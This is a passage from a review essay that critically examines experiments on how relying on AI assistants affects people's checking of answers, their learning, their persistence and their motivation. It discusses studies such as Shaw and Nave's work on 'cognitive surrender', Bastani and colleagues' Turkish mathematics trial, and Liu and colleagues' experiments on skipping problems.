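(The columns for the assistant include puzzles on which participants could have consulted it but didn't. In the third experiment, the figures without AI come from one puzzle per person.)

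Incentives and feedback helped, as Shaw and Nave emphasise. But people with incentives also did much better without AI, so wrong advice still left them about 19 points worse off than working alone, compared with about 12 points for people without incentives. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, because the same people got both.

The second experiment added time pressure. Without a time limit, people solved 47% of the puzzles they had to do alone. Those who consulted the assistant at least twice solved 80% when it was right and 20% when it was wrong. With 30 seconds per puzzle, people solved 33% alone, while these heavier users solved 71% when the assistant was right and 12% when it was wrong. Heavier users with a correct assistant therefore did far better under time pressure than people working alone without a limit. The heavier users had chosen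 to rely on the assistant, so they may already have differed from the others. They scored about the same on a short intelligence test but reported enjoying effortful thinking less.

Across the experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while people who scored higher on the intelligence test or enjoyed thinking more were less likely to.

### Is "cognitive surrender" different from reasonable trust?

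Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which people hand over part of a task but keep thinking about it. They add that surrender is "not inherently irrational", since deferring to a better-informed system can be the best choice.

We can't tell from Shaw and Nave's data how closely anyone checked the assistant's answers. They counted a case as "surrender" when a participant consulted the assistant and followed a wrong answer, and as "offloading" when the participant rejected the wrong answer and solved the puzzle. Of the cases in which people consulted the assistant and got a wrong answer, 73% were surrender and 20% were offloading. In the rest, people rejected the wrong answer but made a mistake of their own. Someone who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing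 counts as having surrendered, just like someone who copied the answer without reading it. The wrong answers were also ones that people find tempting anyway. People working alone in the first experiment got 54% of the puzzles wrong, so many of those who "surrendered" would probably have made the same mistake unaided.

There is also a good case that the participants were being sensible. ChatGPT normally does well on short puzzles like these, and it did badly here only because the researchers had secretly told it to. In the first two experiments, little depended on a correct answer, so L was close to zero and, under the checking rule, checking wasn't worth the effort. Even with an assistant that was wrong about half the time, participants in the first experiment solved about 51% of the puzzles, compared with 46% for people working alone.

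Still, participants assigned to work alone did better than those whose assistant was wrong. Shaw and Nave assigned them at random, so the assistant's wrong answers caused some people to miss puzzles they could have solved. Hardwig's defence of deference doesn't fully cover these people, because many of them could have worked out the price of the ball in a minute or two, whereas his layperson cannot assess the physics behind the theory of relativity.

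Reasonable trust should also depend on how reliable the source is. Participants who could see their results did become more selective, which suggests that their trust was at least partly reasonable. But they saw only a handful of puzzles, hardly enough to outweigh months of good experience with chatbots. A clearer test would give some people an assistant that is wrong 5% of the time and others one that is wrong 50%, let both groups use it for several weeks with feedback, and compare how often they follow it. If the two groups followed it equally often, "surrender" would be a fair word. Shaw and Nave kept the error rate at about half throughout, so their experiments do not settle this.

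### Checking at work

Outside the laboratory, people have real reasons to get things right. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used AI tools at least once a week and collected 936 examples of that use. Workers who were more confident in the AI reported thinking less critically about its output, while those who were more confident in their own ability reported thinking more critically and put effort into checking the AI's answers, refining them and fitting them into their work.

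This survey's results are consistent with people following the checking rule, though critics often cite them as evidence that AI makes people stop thinking. A worker who is confident in the AI believes that e is low, and one who is confident in their own skill believes that h is high. The survey can't show whether those beliefs were right, because it relied on people's own accounts of how hard they had thought and did not measure how often the AI was wrong. Like the survey of 666 people, it also can't show that using AI changed anyone.

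A trial with physicians gives firmer evidence that skilled people follow bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for physicians who saw the unaltered advice.

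So medical expertise and specific training did not fully protect them, which fits Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion about automation bias. But no group worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether bad advice was worse than no advice. The cases were also written exercises, and a doctor might check more carefully with a real patient, because a missed error could do far more harm. But doctors in a busy clinic have less time for each case, and complacency research suggests they would be short of attention.

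### How well people judge their own work with AI

People might check more if they knew how often they were wrong. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants with the assistant rated their confidence in their answers at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for those without it. People who happened to get more wrong answers from the assistant were not significantly less confident. In the third experiment, where participants rated each answer separately, they were about as confident on puzzles where the assistant was wrong as on those where it was right.

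People working alone were also overconfident, rating their confidence at 65 but solving 46% of the puzzles. With the assistant, the gap between confidence and success widened from about 20 points to about 26, though the two can only be compared roughly because a confidence rating is not quite a prediction of one's score. Higher confidence would have been justified if the assistant had been as reliable as participants presumably expected. But their confidence was hardly any help in telling which answers to check.

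People can also misjudge whether an assistant is helping them. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on real tasks done by 16 experienced programmers. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. Coding tools have improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown is probably out of date, but there is less reason to think people have become better at judging their own speed. The programmers seem to have judged the work by how easy it felt, like the students who reread a passage and felt sure they would remember it.

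These results weaken the reassuring interpretation of the checking rule. A user can follow the rule and still go wrong if their estimates of e and h are poor, and the results suggest that ordinary experience doesn't always correct those estimates. A mistake nobody notices doesn't lower anyone's opinion of the assistant. Cognitive forcing, which makes users commit to an answer before they see the machine's, would at least show them where the two answers differ.

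### Do people adopt an assistant's opinions?

Checking is harder still when the answer is an opinion. A user can test whether the ball costs 5 cents, but can't test in the same way whether social media is good for society. If people accept an assistant's opinions as readily as its answers to puzzles, they may not find out that anything went wrong.

In an early experiment, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had about 1,500 people write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had a writing assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences and was set up to favour one side. People with the assistant were more likely to argue for its side in their posts, and their own views, surveyed afterwards, also shifted towards it.

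The assistant ran on GPT-3, which is now very old, and today's models write much more persuasively. But the experiment measured people's views right after a single writing task, so it can't show whether the change lasted. The way the assistant influenced people may also matter more than the quality of the model. Participants who accepted a suggestion presented its argument as their own and then had to continue it, and people may come to believe things partly because they have just written them.

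## Does help from AI leave learners weaker or stronger on their own?

A student who accepts an assistant's answer without checking it may learn from it, as people learn from worked examples in a textbook, or may just copy it down. In randomised experiments, Turkish high-school students and software developers learning a new tool scored lower on unaided tests after using AI, while American undergraduates reading up on a technical subject and adults practising cover letters scored higher. The disagreement is too large to put down to chance, so it is presumably due to differences in the tasks, the tools or the users.

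### Losses in mathematics and programming

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment mentioned earlier, in which a plain chatbot raised students' practice scores but lowered their exam scores. It took place in autumn 2023 at a large high school in Turkey, in about 50 classes across three grades. Each class had four 90-minute sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a course topic, and students worked on practice problems and then took a closed-book exam with no help. Each exam problem closely matched a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards grades.

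The classes differed only in the help they had during practice. Some had just their textbooks and notes. Others also had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT that ran on GPT-4. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but had instructions to give hints and never the full solution. Its instructions also contained the correct solution to each problem and teachers' notes on common mistakes.

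During practice, students with only books averaged 28% of the marks, those with GPT Base about 42%, and those with GPT Tutor about 65%. In the exam, students who had practised with only books averaged 32%, those who had practised with GPT Base about 27%, and those who had practised with GPT Tutor almost exactly the same as the books-only group. The loss from GPT Base was about 0.19 standard deviations, small by the usual rule of thumb, but it appeared after a single period of practice. Because of sampling error, the true loss could be anywhere from about 1 to 10 points.

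GPT Base was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times. Bastani and colleagues found little sign that its mistakes misled the students. Where GPT Base tended to reason wrongly about a practice problem, the students using it did much worse on that problem, but no worse than usual on the matching exam problem. Its arithmetic slips also hurt their practice scores about as much as its reasoning errors did, although the students knew enough arithmetic to catch the slips. Their most common message was "What is the answer?" This evidence suggests that the students were copying its answers. If so, a more accurate chatbot would not have prevented the loss, and today's models, which rarely get school mathematics wrong, could well cause it too.

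Students who used GPT Tutor scored more than twice as high in practice as those with books, but learned no more. They still believed that it had helped them do better in the exam, and students with GPT Base didn't notice that they had done worse.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a larger loss among people who could already program. Anthropic, the AI company behind the study, recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who used the programming language Python at least once a week. None knew Trio, a package of ready-made code for writing programs that handle several tasks at once. They had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. One group had an AI assistant that could see their code and write a correct version on request, and the other coded by hand. A few minutes later, everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

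The engineers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67%, a Cohen's d of 0.74. The sample was small, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The engineers without AI had made more errors while coding, and Anthropic suspects that they learned to debug by fixing them. Fixing errors would then be a desirable difficulty of the kind the Bjorks describe, but the experiment didn't test this explanation. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance.

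Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the engineers' screens and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How the engineer used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
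| Had it write the code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code alone | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The 12 people who asked for explanations averaged about 69%, slightly more than the engineers without AI, and the other 12 averaged about 33%. This is weak evidence that AI does no harm to people who ask it to explain things, because the groups are tiny (the 86% comes from two people) and the engineers chose how to work. Someone who grasped Trio quickly could ask about concepts and write the code alone, and would have done well on the quiz anyway. Anthropic says that this part of the study doesn't establish cause and effect.

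### Gains in learning about a topic and rewriting letters

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) studied 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States in spring 2025. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing method CRISPR and write an essay of about 500 words on it. Everyone got a short introductory text and could search the web. A randomly chosen half could also use ChatGPT or any other AI tool. All the students then answered five multiple-choice questions unaided. About a week later, they answered ten new questions and wrote a second essay, again without AI. They had not been told to expect another test.

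On the first test, students without AI got 56.3% of the questions right, and those with AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher, or 0.27 standard deviations. On a longer test a week later, students without AI got 49.5% right, and those with AI scored 5.1 points higher. This was also 0.27 standard deviations, because scores varied less on the second test. About a third of the students who were allowed to use ChatGPT never did, so the effect on those who used it was probably larger. Contractor and Reyes estimate it at about 0.4 standard deviations. The results on both tests are imprecise, and the true effect of access could be anywhere from almost zero to about 0.5 standard deviations.

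Human graders who didn't know which group an essay came from, together with an AI grader, also rated the second essays of students who had used AI higher for style and relevance to the question. The rise in overall quality was small enough that it could be due to chance. The weakest quarter of students, whether ranked by college grades or admission-test scores, gained almost nothing from access to AI on the first test.

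On the first test, 4.9% of students without AI admitted cheating or were seen cheating by a supervisor, and the rate was 12.6 percentage points higher among students with AI. Cheaters scored 17.4 points more than other students, so Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating explains about 2.2 points of the AI group's 6.7-point lead. This estimate would be too low if the cheaters would otherwise have done badly. But cheating could explain the whole lead only if it added about 53 points to the score of each extra cheater in the AI group, which is between two and three questions out of five. Cheating also can't easily explain the AI group's lead a week later, when the questions were new.

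Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Coach not crutch*, found gains even from a tool that did the whole task for learners. In the first of three experiments in the February 2026 revision, 2,238 adults recruited online took a short lesson on five principles of professional writing, such as "less is more". Some then practised on a badly written cover letter with a tool that instantly rewrote it according to the principles. Others practised without the tool, and the rest didn't practise. Afterwards, everyone had seven minutes to improve a new letter without AI.

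People who had practised with the tool wrote better letters than those who had practised alone (d = 0.38), although they had typed only about a quarter as much. The lead was just as large a day later (d = 0.41). When Lira and colleagues described the experiment to 150 other people, about 65% predicted that practising alone would teach more than practising with AI.

In another experiment, with 2,997 people, practice with the tool led to better letters than personal feedback from professional editors (d = 0.20) or a Google search for examples and tips (d = 0.46). These effects may be smaller in practice, because a language model marked the letters on how well they followed the same five principles that the tool applied. The difference was smaller when human readers compared pairs of letters and said which applicant they would rather interview. In the first experiment, they chose letters from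 the group that practised with AI 54% of the time and letters from the group that practised alone 50% of the time. They showed no preference between letters from people who practised with AI and letters from people who received feedback from editors.

In the last experiment, with 2,003 people, some participants didn't use the tool and only looked at a letter it had rewritten, which they couldn't edit. They improved as much as people who practised with the tool and more than people who practised alone, and they spent over two minutes less on the task than people using the tool.

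The table gives the results of all these experiments in standard deviations. A minus sign means that the people who had help from AI did worse.

| Task and type of help | Comparison group | Unaided test the same day | Later unaided test |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, plain chatbot | Textbook and notes | −0.19 | None |
| School mathematics, hints only | Textbook and notes | −0.01 | None |
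| Programming with a new library | Coding by hand | −0.74 | None |
| Learning about a technology | Reading and web search | +0.27 | +0.27 after a week |
| Practising cover letters with AI | Practising alone | +0.38 | +0.41 after a day |
| Looking at an AI-written letter | Practising alone | +0.37 | +0.32 after a day |

Contractor and Reyes combined their own estimates with 22 others from 13 randomised experiments, all of which gave students an unaided test and compared AI with no AI. The average effect was a gain of 0.18 standard deviations. Six of the 22 other estimates were negative, but only the one for the plain chatbot in Turkey was below −0.07. Harm as large as in Turkey therefore seems unusual among students, and it seems fairly common for AI to have no effect.

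But the average is a poor guide to what an ordinary chatbot does. Many of the experiments tested special tutors or teacher-guided lessons, which produced some of the largest gains. The analysis also left out working professionals and people recruited online, so it excluded both the loss that Shen and Tamkin found and the gains that Lira and colleagues found.

### Can time or the type of test explain the difference?

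The losses all come from tests taken within minutes or hours, while both experiments with a later test found gains. The timing of the tests can't explain the conflict, because the gains were already there on the first day. But the losses might have changed later. In one small trial that Contractor and Reyes summarise, 69 children and teenagers learned to program, some with an AI tool that wrote code. The two groups did about equally well straight after the training, and a week later the AI group was ahead by 0.41 standard deviations, a marginally significant difference. In Roediger and Karpicke's experiment, however, students who reread a passage started ahead and fell behind within a week. A loss like the one in Turkey could therefore shrink or grow, and that experiment had no later test to show which.

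Finishing sooner, and so studying less, does not seem to explain why AI harms learning in some studies and not others. At Middlebury, students with and without AI spent almost the same time on the task, about 33 minutes, so stopping early could not have reduced their learning. But the Turkish students also practised within a lesson of fixed length, and they did worse. Shen and Tamkin's engineers saved only about two minutes, hardly enough to explain a loss of 17 points. People who practised cover letters with AI spent less time than those who practised alone, yet learned more.

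Time probably matters much more outside the laboratory. Contractor and Reyes stress that their result concerns learning per unit of time, and that many students use AI precisely to save time. Students without AI went from about 31% correct before the study period to 56% after it, a gain of roughly 26 points, while students with AI gained about 32 points. By a rough calculation that assumes learning rises in proportion to time, a student with AI would match the others after about 28 minutes instead of 35, and one who used AI to finish in 15 minutes would learn considerably less. Students probably learn more in the first few minutes of study than in the last few, so the real break-even point may be earlier, but a student who hands over the whole assignment would surely learn less than one who works without AI. Research on homework in Chinese schools, which Contractor and Reyes cite, found that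 exam scores fell most among students who seemed to hand over their assignments this way.

The tests also measured different things. Students in Turkey had to solve problems like those they had practised, whereas the Middlebury test mostly measured knowledge and understanding of a subject. Several results don't fit the plausible explanation that chatbots are good at conveying facts but bad for skills that people acquire by repetition. People got better at writing cover letters, which is a skill, and AI users also did worse on the questions about concepts in Shen and Tamkin's quiz. Contractor and Reyes also describe a trial at the Technical University of Munich in which 275 programming students did a Java exercise with a special AI tutor, with ChatGPT or without AI. Both kinds of AI raised scores on the exercise, but neither affected scores on a later knowledge test.

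*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* (2026), a meta-analysis, found that generative AI had slightly larger benefits for problem-solving tasks than for acquiring knowledge. This is the opposite of what this explanation predicts, though the difference was not statistically significant. The type of test may still matter, but it doesn't explain why some results are gains and others are losses.

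### Does it depend on how people use the assistant?

Contractor and Reyes think much depends on how students use AI, and they looked for evidence in their own students' conversations with ChatGPT. They used a language model to separate direct-answer use (which they call automation), in which a student asks for finished text, from explanatory use (augmentation), in which a student asks for explanations or feedback while doing the work. They compared each type of user with all the students who had no AI. The table shows the differences, in standard deviations.

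| | Test, same day | Test, a week later | Essay, same day | Essay, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-answer users | +0.33 | +0.19 | +0.54 | +0.02 |
| Explanatory users | +0.44 | +0.29 | +0.05 | +0.22 |

The essay scores fit the idea well. Direct-answer users handed in much better essays on the first day, presumably because ChatGPT had written large parts of them. An AI detector attributed 54% of their text to AI, compared with 21% for explanatory users. The direct-answer users' advantage disappeared when they had to write without ChatGPT.

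The test scores are much weaker support. The two groups' leads shrank by almost the same amount over the week, 0.14 and 0.15. Direct-answer users also ended up slightly ahead of students without AI, so these scores are no evidence that asking for finished text did harm. There were only about 29 direct-answer users and 43 explanatory users on the first day, and some students were in both groups. The differences between the groups on the test and the essay a week later could easily be due to chance.

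The main problem is that students chose how to use ChatGPT, which a larger sample would not solve. A student who finds gene editing fascinating will probably ask more questions and also remember more a week later, even if the answers made no difference. Tiredness or boredom may lead another student both to ask for a finished essay and to do badly on the test. The comparison of Shen and Tamkin's engineers has the same problem, so neither comparison can prove that the style of use caused the difference in scores.

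Better evidence comes from experiments that randomly varied how people used AI. *Guidance Over Adoption* (Gallegos, 2026) reports two trials of a chatbot built for an econometrics course at a university in Chile. Before the midterm exam, a random third of 303 students got emails encouraging them to use the chatbot. The emails increased use of the chatbot but didn't raise scores. Before the final exam, about half of 289 students got emails on how to use it as a tutor by asking for step-by-step reasoning, having it set practice questions, and verifying its answers. These students scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on the exam than the others and were 12 percentage points more likely to pass.

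This shows that good advice can help, but it doesn't quite show that students gained because they switched from asking for direct answers to asking for explanations. The emails increased the share of students who reported using the chatbot like a tutor by only 10 percentage points. If those students accounted for the entire gain, each would have improved by about 2.1 standard deviations, which is implausibly large. The emails probably also helped students who already used the chatbot as a tutor, for instance by giving them ready-made prompts for practice questions. Since everyone had access to the chatbot, the trial can't show how either group would have done without AI.

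The Turkish experiment is also a randomised test of sorts, because GPT Tutor made it hard for students to get direct answers and GPT Base did not. Students with GPT Tutor scored about five points higher in the exam than those with GPT Base. But GPT Tutor also had the correct solutions and the teachers' notes, so its advantage might not come only from withholding answers. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT Base's wrong reasoning didn't carry over to the exam, which makes it more likely that withholding answers mattered most.

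Contractor and Reyes report two other trials with different results. In one, 95 undergraduates reviewed material on construction engineering. Those who used AI with a structured method for writing prompts scored 0.86 standard deviations higher than students who had only lecture slides, while those who used it without guidance scored 0.09 higher. In the other, 334 university students in Berlin studied economics from a textbook. An AI tutor raised their exam scores by 0.34 standard deviations if they could use it from the start, and by 0.13 if they first had to read alone for ten minutes. Making students work without help first brought no visible benefit in that trial, though it may often be a good idea.

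The strongest evidence against the idea is an experiment by Lira and colleagues, in which people who just looked at a finished cover letter learned more than those who practised alone. They asked no questions, got no explanations and did none of the rewriting themselves, which is about as close to pure direct-answer use as an experiment can get. People were assigned to this condition at random, so motivation can't explain the difference.

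### What the assistant replaced

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) interprets the trials as suggesting that the effect depends on how people and AI divide the mental work, not on the technology itself. This explanation fits the Turkish students better than it fits the people who read a cover letter. We can account for both if we also ask what learners would have done without AI and how much they would have learned from doing that.

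Practising cover letters alone taught people hardly anything. A day after the first experiment, those who had practised alone wrote no better than people who hadn't practised (d = 0.05). They had spent about four minutes rewriting one letter and then received a single suggestion for improvement. The AI tool therefore replaced practice that helped very little, and it supplied a good example, which helped more. Readers can also see most of what makes a cover letter good by reading it. Lira and colleagues doubt that examples would work as well in mathematics or programming, where a final answer often doesn't show how someone reached it.

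In Turkey, teachers had written the problems specifically for practice, and each exam problem resembled one of them, so students who copied the answers missed useful preparation for the exam. GPT Base usually gave a worked solution, so these students had examples too. But about half of the examples were wrong, and students seem not to have read them closely, since they missed even simple arithmetic errors. They could also earn marks for the practice problems by copying. People who saw the finished cover letter, by contrast, had nothing to copy it into and little to do except read it.

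The Middlebury students fall somewhere in between. Those with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing, about 48% instead of 53%, and a larger share reading and searching. For someone with half an hour to learn what carbon capture is, that was probably a good trade. Students who draft an essay with their sources open are mostly not recalling anything from memory, so they lose little by drafting less, despite the evidence that people remember more when they produce material than when they reread it.

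This explanation allows for gains in mathematics if the AI adds to students' practice instead of replacing it. In two studies, students who got AI help still had problems to solve. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains*, gave 274 people algebra or statistics problems. Those who got hints written by ChatGPT learned more than those who got no help. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, tested an AI tutor within an exercise program that had students aim for three correct answers in a row. They found gains on a delayed test, mainly on material that students had practised, but these were only marginally significant.

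These experiments were not designed to be compared, and they differ in many other ways, including the learners' ages and the quality of the models. A direct test could compare students who read a chatbot's worked solutions instead of doing practice problems, students who read the same solutions before doing a fresh set of problems, and students who practise alone. If the explanation is right, the first group should do worst and the second should do best.

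Such a test would also need to record how long students kept trying, because people in Liu and colleagues' trials gave up more often after help from AI.

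## Do people give up sooner after using an assistant?

Liu and colleagues measured giving up with a skip button. They recruited adults in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and gave them problems to answer or skip. Everyone earned a fixed fee and wrong answers carried no penalty, so someone who was stuck could just guess. The researchers therefore treat a skip as a decision not to engage, independent of ability.

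In the first experiment, people worked through 12 fraction problems, from simple sums such as 3/5 + 1/4 to three-step calculations. A randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given the model each problem and its solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get a correct reply. Then the assistant was removed, and everyone did the same three problems alone. People with the assistant knew it would be missing for some problems, but not which ones. The second experiment had almost the same design. The third used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college admission test, with five questions before the assistant was removed and three afterwards.

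| Test without AI | Solved: AI group | Solved: control | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control | Correct when tried: AI group | Correct when tried: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, fractions | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% | 71% | 82% |
| Experiment 2, fractions | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% | 79% | 83% |
| Experiment 3, reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% | 83% | 90% |

(The last two columns are calculated from the others.)

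The AI group did worse even on the problems they tried. If they had skipped as rarely as the control group and solved the extra problems at their usual rate, the gap in solved problems would have shrunk by less than half. Giving up therefore explains only part of the gap, probably less than half.

### How large is the difference in skipping?

The first experiment has a serious flaw, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They dropped anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with GPT-5 could solve three problems without knowing any arithmetic. These rules removed 41 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. If the groups were alike to begin with, the AI group kept about 42 people whom the rules would have removed from the control group. If those 42 solved none of the test problems, the rest of the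 AI group averaged about 74%, no worse than the control group. If they skipped about half of the test problems, they could also account for all the extra skipping.

In the second experiment, the researchers gave everyone three easy problems before the assistant appeared and excluded people who solved none. This time, that removed about 12% of the AI group and 13% of the control group. The gap in solved problems shrank from 16 points to 6, and the gap in skipping shrank from 9 points to 3. The difference in skipping could easily be due to chance, since the true effect could be anything from about 2 points less skipping to about 6 points more.

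The reading experiment found a clearer difference in skipping, but it rests on few skips, roughly 20 in the AI group and two or three in the control group. The skips include answers given in under five seconds, which is too fast to have read the texts. When the researchers removed the two lowest scorers from the AI group, the skip rate was still 6% in that group against 1% in the control group. A rough average of the second and third experiments, weighted by precision, gives an effect on skipping of about d = 0.17, which is small but probably not just chance.

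### Skipping among people who asked for answers

After the second experiment, the researchers asked people in the AI group how they had used the assistant. The 61% who had mainly asked for answers skipped 13% of the test problems and solved 65%. Those who had mainly asked for hints or clarification skipped 5% and solved 76%, much like the control group. This fits the idea that asking for direct answers causes the harm, but people chose how to use the assistant, and Liu and colleagues say the comparison is not necessarily causal.

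These groups had done about equally well on the three easy problems at the start, but those problems seem to have missed a difference between them. The 37 people who said they never used the assistant had worked alone, like the control group, but they solved 89% of the test problems, compared with 77% for the control group. The most likely reason is that people who ignore an available source of answers are more motivated or better at fractions than average. By the same logic, those who asked for answers straight away probably included many who would have skipped hard problems even without the assistant.

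### Why might ten minutes of help reduce persistence?

Liu and colleagues suggest two mechanisms. The first is a shifted reference point. When an assistant finishes every task in seconds, people may start to expect that speed, and a three-step fraction problem then feels like more work than it did before. Each task handed over would make the next unaided task less attractive. The second is a loss of self-knowledge. People learn what they can solve by struggling with problems and solving them, so those who always ask an assistant never find out and may give up on problems within their reach. In Live Science's *10 minutes is all it takes*, Liu relates the worry to desirable difficulties.

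We can't tell from the skip rates whether either mechanism was at work, but other research is relevant to the first. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave people very simple tasks, such as adding 27 and 56. In one experiment, half the participants, chosen at random, did two tasks with a chatbot and the rest did them alone. Everyone then did two more easy tasks and could choose whether to use the chatbot. Those who had started with it chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for the others. They were also less likely to think the tasks would be quicker to do alone, although in another of the experiments using AI slowed people down by about ten seconds on easy tasks.

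This is good evidence that using an assistant leads to more use, at least within one session. It is weaker evidence that unaided work starts to feel harder, since people may have just carried on with what they were already doing. Yu and colleagues also asked people to predict how long a task would take alone and how much effort it would demand. The time predictions were about right (99 seconds predicted, 94 actual), but people expected the task to demand more effort than it did (2.66 against 2.36 on a seven-point scale). So people seem to overestimate the effort of working unaided, but they may have done so before they ever used AI.

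*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), a diary study, comes closer to showing the shifted reference point that Liu and colleagues describe. Knowledge workers who went without language models often underestimated how long their work would take. They found it unexpectedly hard to think up and refine search terms, which had once been routine, and one gave up on organising information they would normally have given to a model. Some turned to other people and found them more helpful than the model. The participants were used to having the tool, though, and the study had no comparison group.

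### Practice, annoyance and fixed pay

Practice could explain the fraction results more simply. The control group had just done 11 or 12 problems by hand, and Liu and colleagues chose fractions partly because people get better at them with practice. One of the three test problems was an exact repeat of an earlier one. Someone who has just worked through several problems is more likely to know how to start the next, and someone who doesn't know how to start is more likely to skip, so skipping depends partly on ability. Guessing carried no penalty, but a guess at a three-step fraction problem is almost certain to be wrong, so a person might reasonably not bother.

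Lack of practice is a less convincing explanation for the reading results, because answering five questions can't improve an adult's reading much. Practice might still help a little, since nearly all the questions were about how one text's author would respond to another text. A third group that spent the ten minutes on something unrelated would help settle this. If it skipped as often as the AI group, missed practice would probably be the cause, and if it skipped less, the assistant would seem to have an effect of its own.

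The groups also had different instructions. In the second experiment, the researchers strongly encouraged the control group to use pen and paper and take their time, while they encouraged the AI group to use the assistant however they liked, including for answers. People already working on paper will probably find another fraction problem less tedious. The researchers also advised the control group in the reading experiment to take their time. Some of the difference in persistence may therefore come from the instructions.

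People may also give up sooner because losing a useful tool is annoying. flyingpenguin's blog post *Skinner’s AI* argues that the experiments show ordinary extinction, the drop in a behaviour when a reliable reward stops. In the second experiment, the control group also lost a sidebar, which contained worked solutions to the three easy problems. This controlled for the change on the screen, but people had already seen those solutions and can't have missed them much. Annoyance should wear off sooner than a real loss of persistence, but three test problems are too few to tell them apart.

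Both groups received fixed pay, so it can't explain the difference by itself. But it limits what the result means, because the experiments measured how long people keep trying when they have nothing to gain. Shaw and Nave found that money and feedback together made people about twice as likely to reject an assistant's wrong answers, and a bonus for correct answers might also have reduced the skipping. *Persistence Study Results*, an open online project that reuses the fraction problems, adds confidence ratings and optional bonus problems to see who continues when they don't have to. Both additions are sensible, but the project is presented as a demonstration, not a serious replication.

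### A semester of hints

Each of these experiments lasted about 15 minutes, and the test came immediately after people lost access to the assistant. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the effect would last for hours or days, or whether it would grow or fade with daily use. Their assistant was also as helpful as possible, because it already had the solutions. That hardly matters for fractions, which current models can do anyway, but on harder work an assistant would give more wrong answers, and people might have to keep thinking.

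A longer trial found no sign that students gave up sooner. Zhou, Pankiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of LLM Feedback on Learner Persistence in Programming*, followed 257 students in a compulsory first-semester programming course at a European university. When a program failed to compile, meaning the computer couldn't translate the code into a form it could run, everyone saw the standard error message. In the first half of each of 14 modules, a random half of the students also got a GPT-4 hint that explained the error and how to fix it but didn't rewrite the code. The hints stopped in the second half of each module.

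Zhou and colleagues measured persistence in eight ways, including the number of attempts, the time spent and the share of tasks solved. After the hints stopped, the groups did not differ significantly on any of them. If anything, the students who had lost the hints solved slightly more tasks, and the margin of error allows for a shortfall of at most about 1.5 percentage points. These students lost their hints repeatedly during the course, so annoyance at losing a tool did not have much effect here either.

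The students had to write the code themselves throughout, so they kept practising. They were more like the people in the fraction experiment who asked for hints than those who asked for answers. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI help doesn't reduce persistence in general, but it provides little evidence about students who have an assistant write their programs.

It also shows that giving up less is not always better. While the hints were available, students who got them were less likely to spend an unusually long time on a task or to "wheel spin" (submit seven or more attempts without solving the problem). Their scores were slightly higher, even though time spent alone would have suggested that the hints made them less persistent.

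### Boredom and enjoyment

People may also keep working but care less about the work. *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (Wu, 2025) reports four experiments with more than 3,500 people, who did office tasks such as drafting an email or writing a performance review. After using ChatGPT for one task and then doing another alone, people felt more in control but more bored, and less intrinsically motivated, or interested in the work for its own sake. Fortune (2025) reports that motivation fell by 11% and boredom rose by 20%. In the American Association for Physician Leadership's *Research*, the researchers suggest that AI takes over the most demanding parts of a task, which are often the most engaging. However, these results are people's ratings of their own feelings, and people can be bored by a task and still do it properly.

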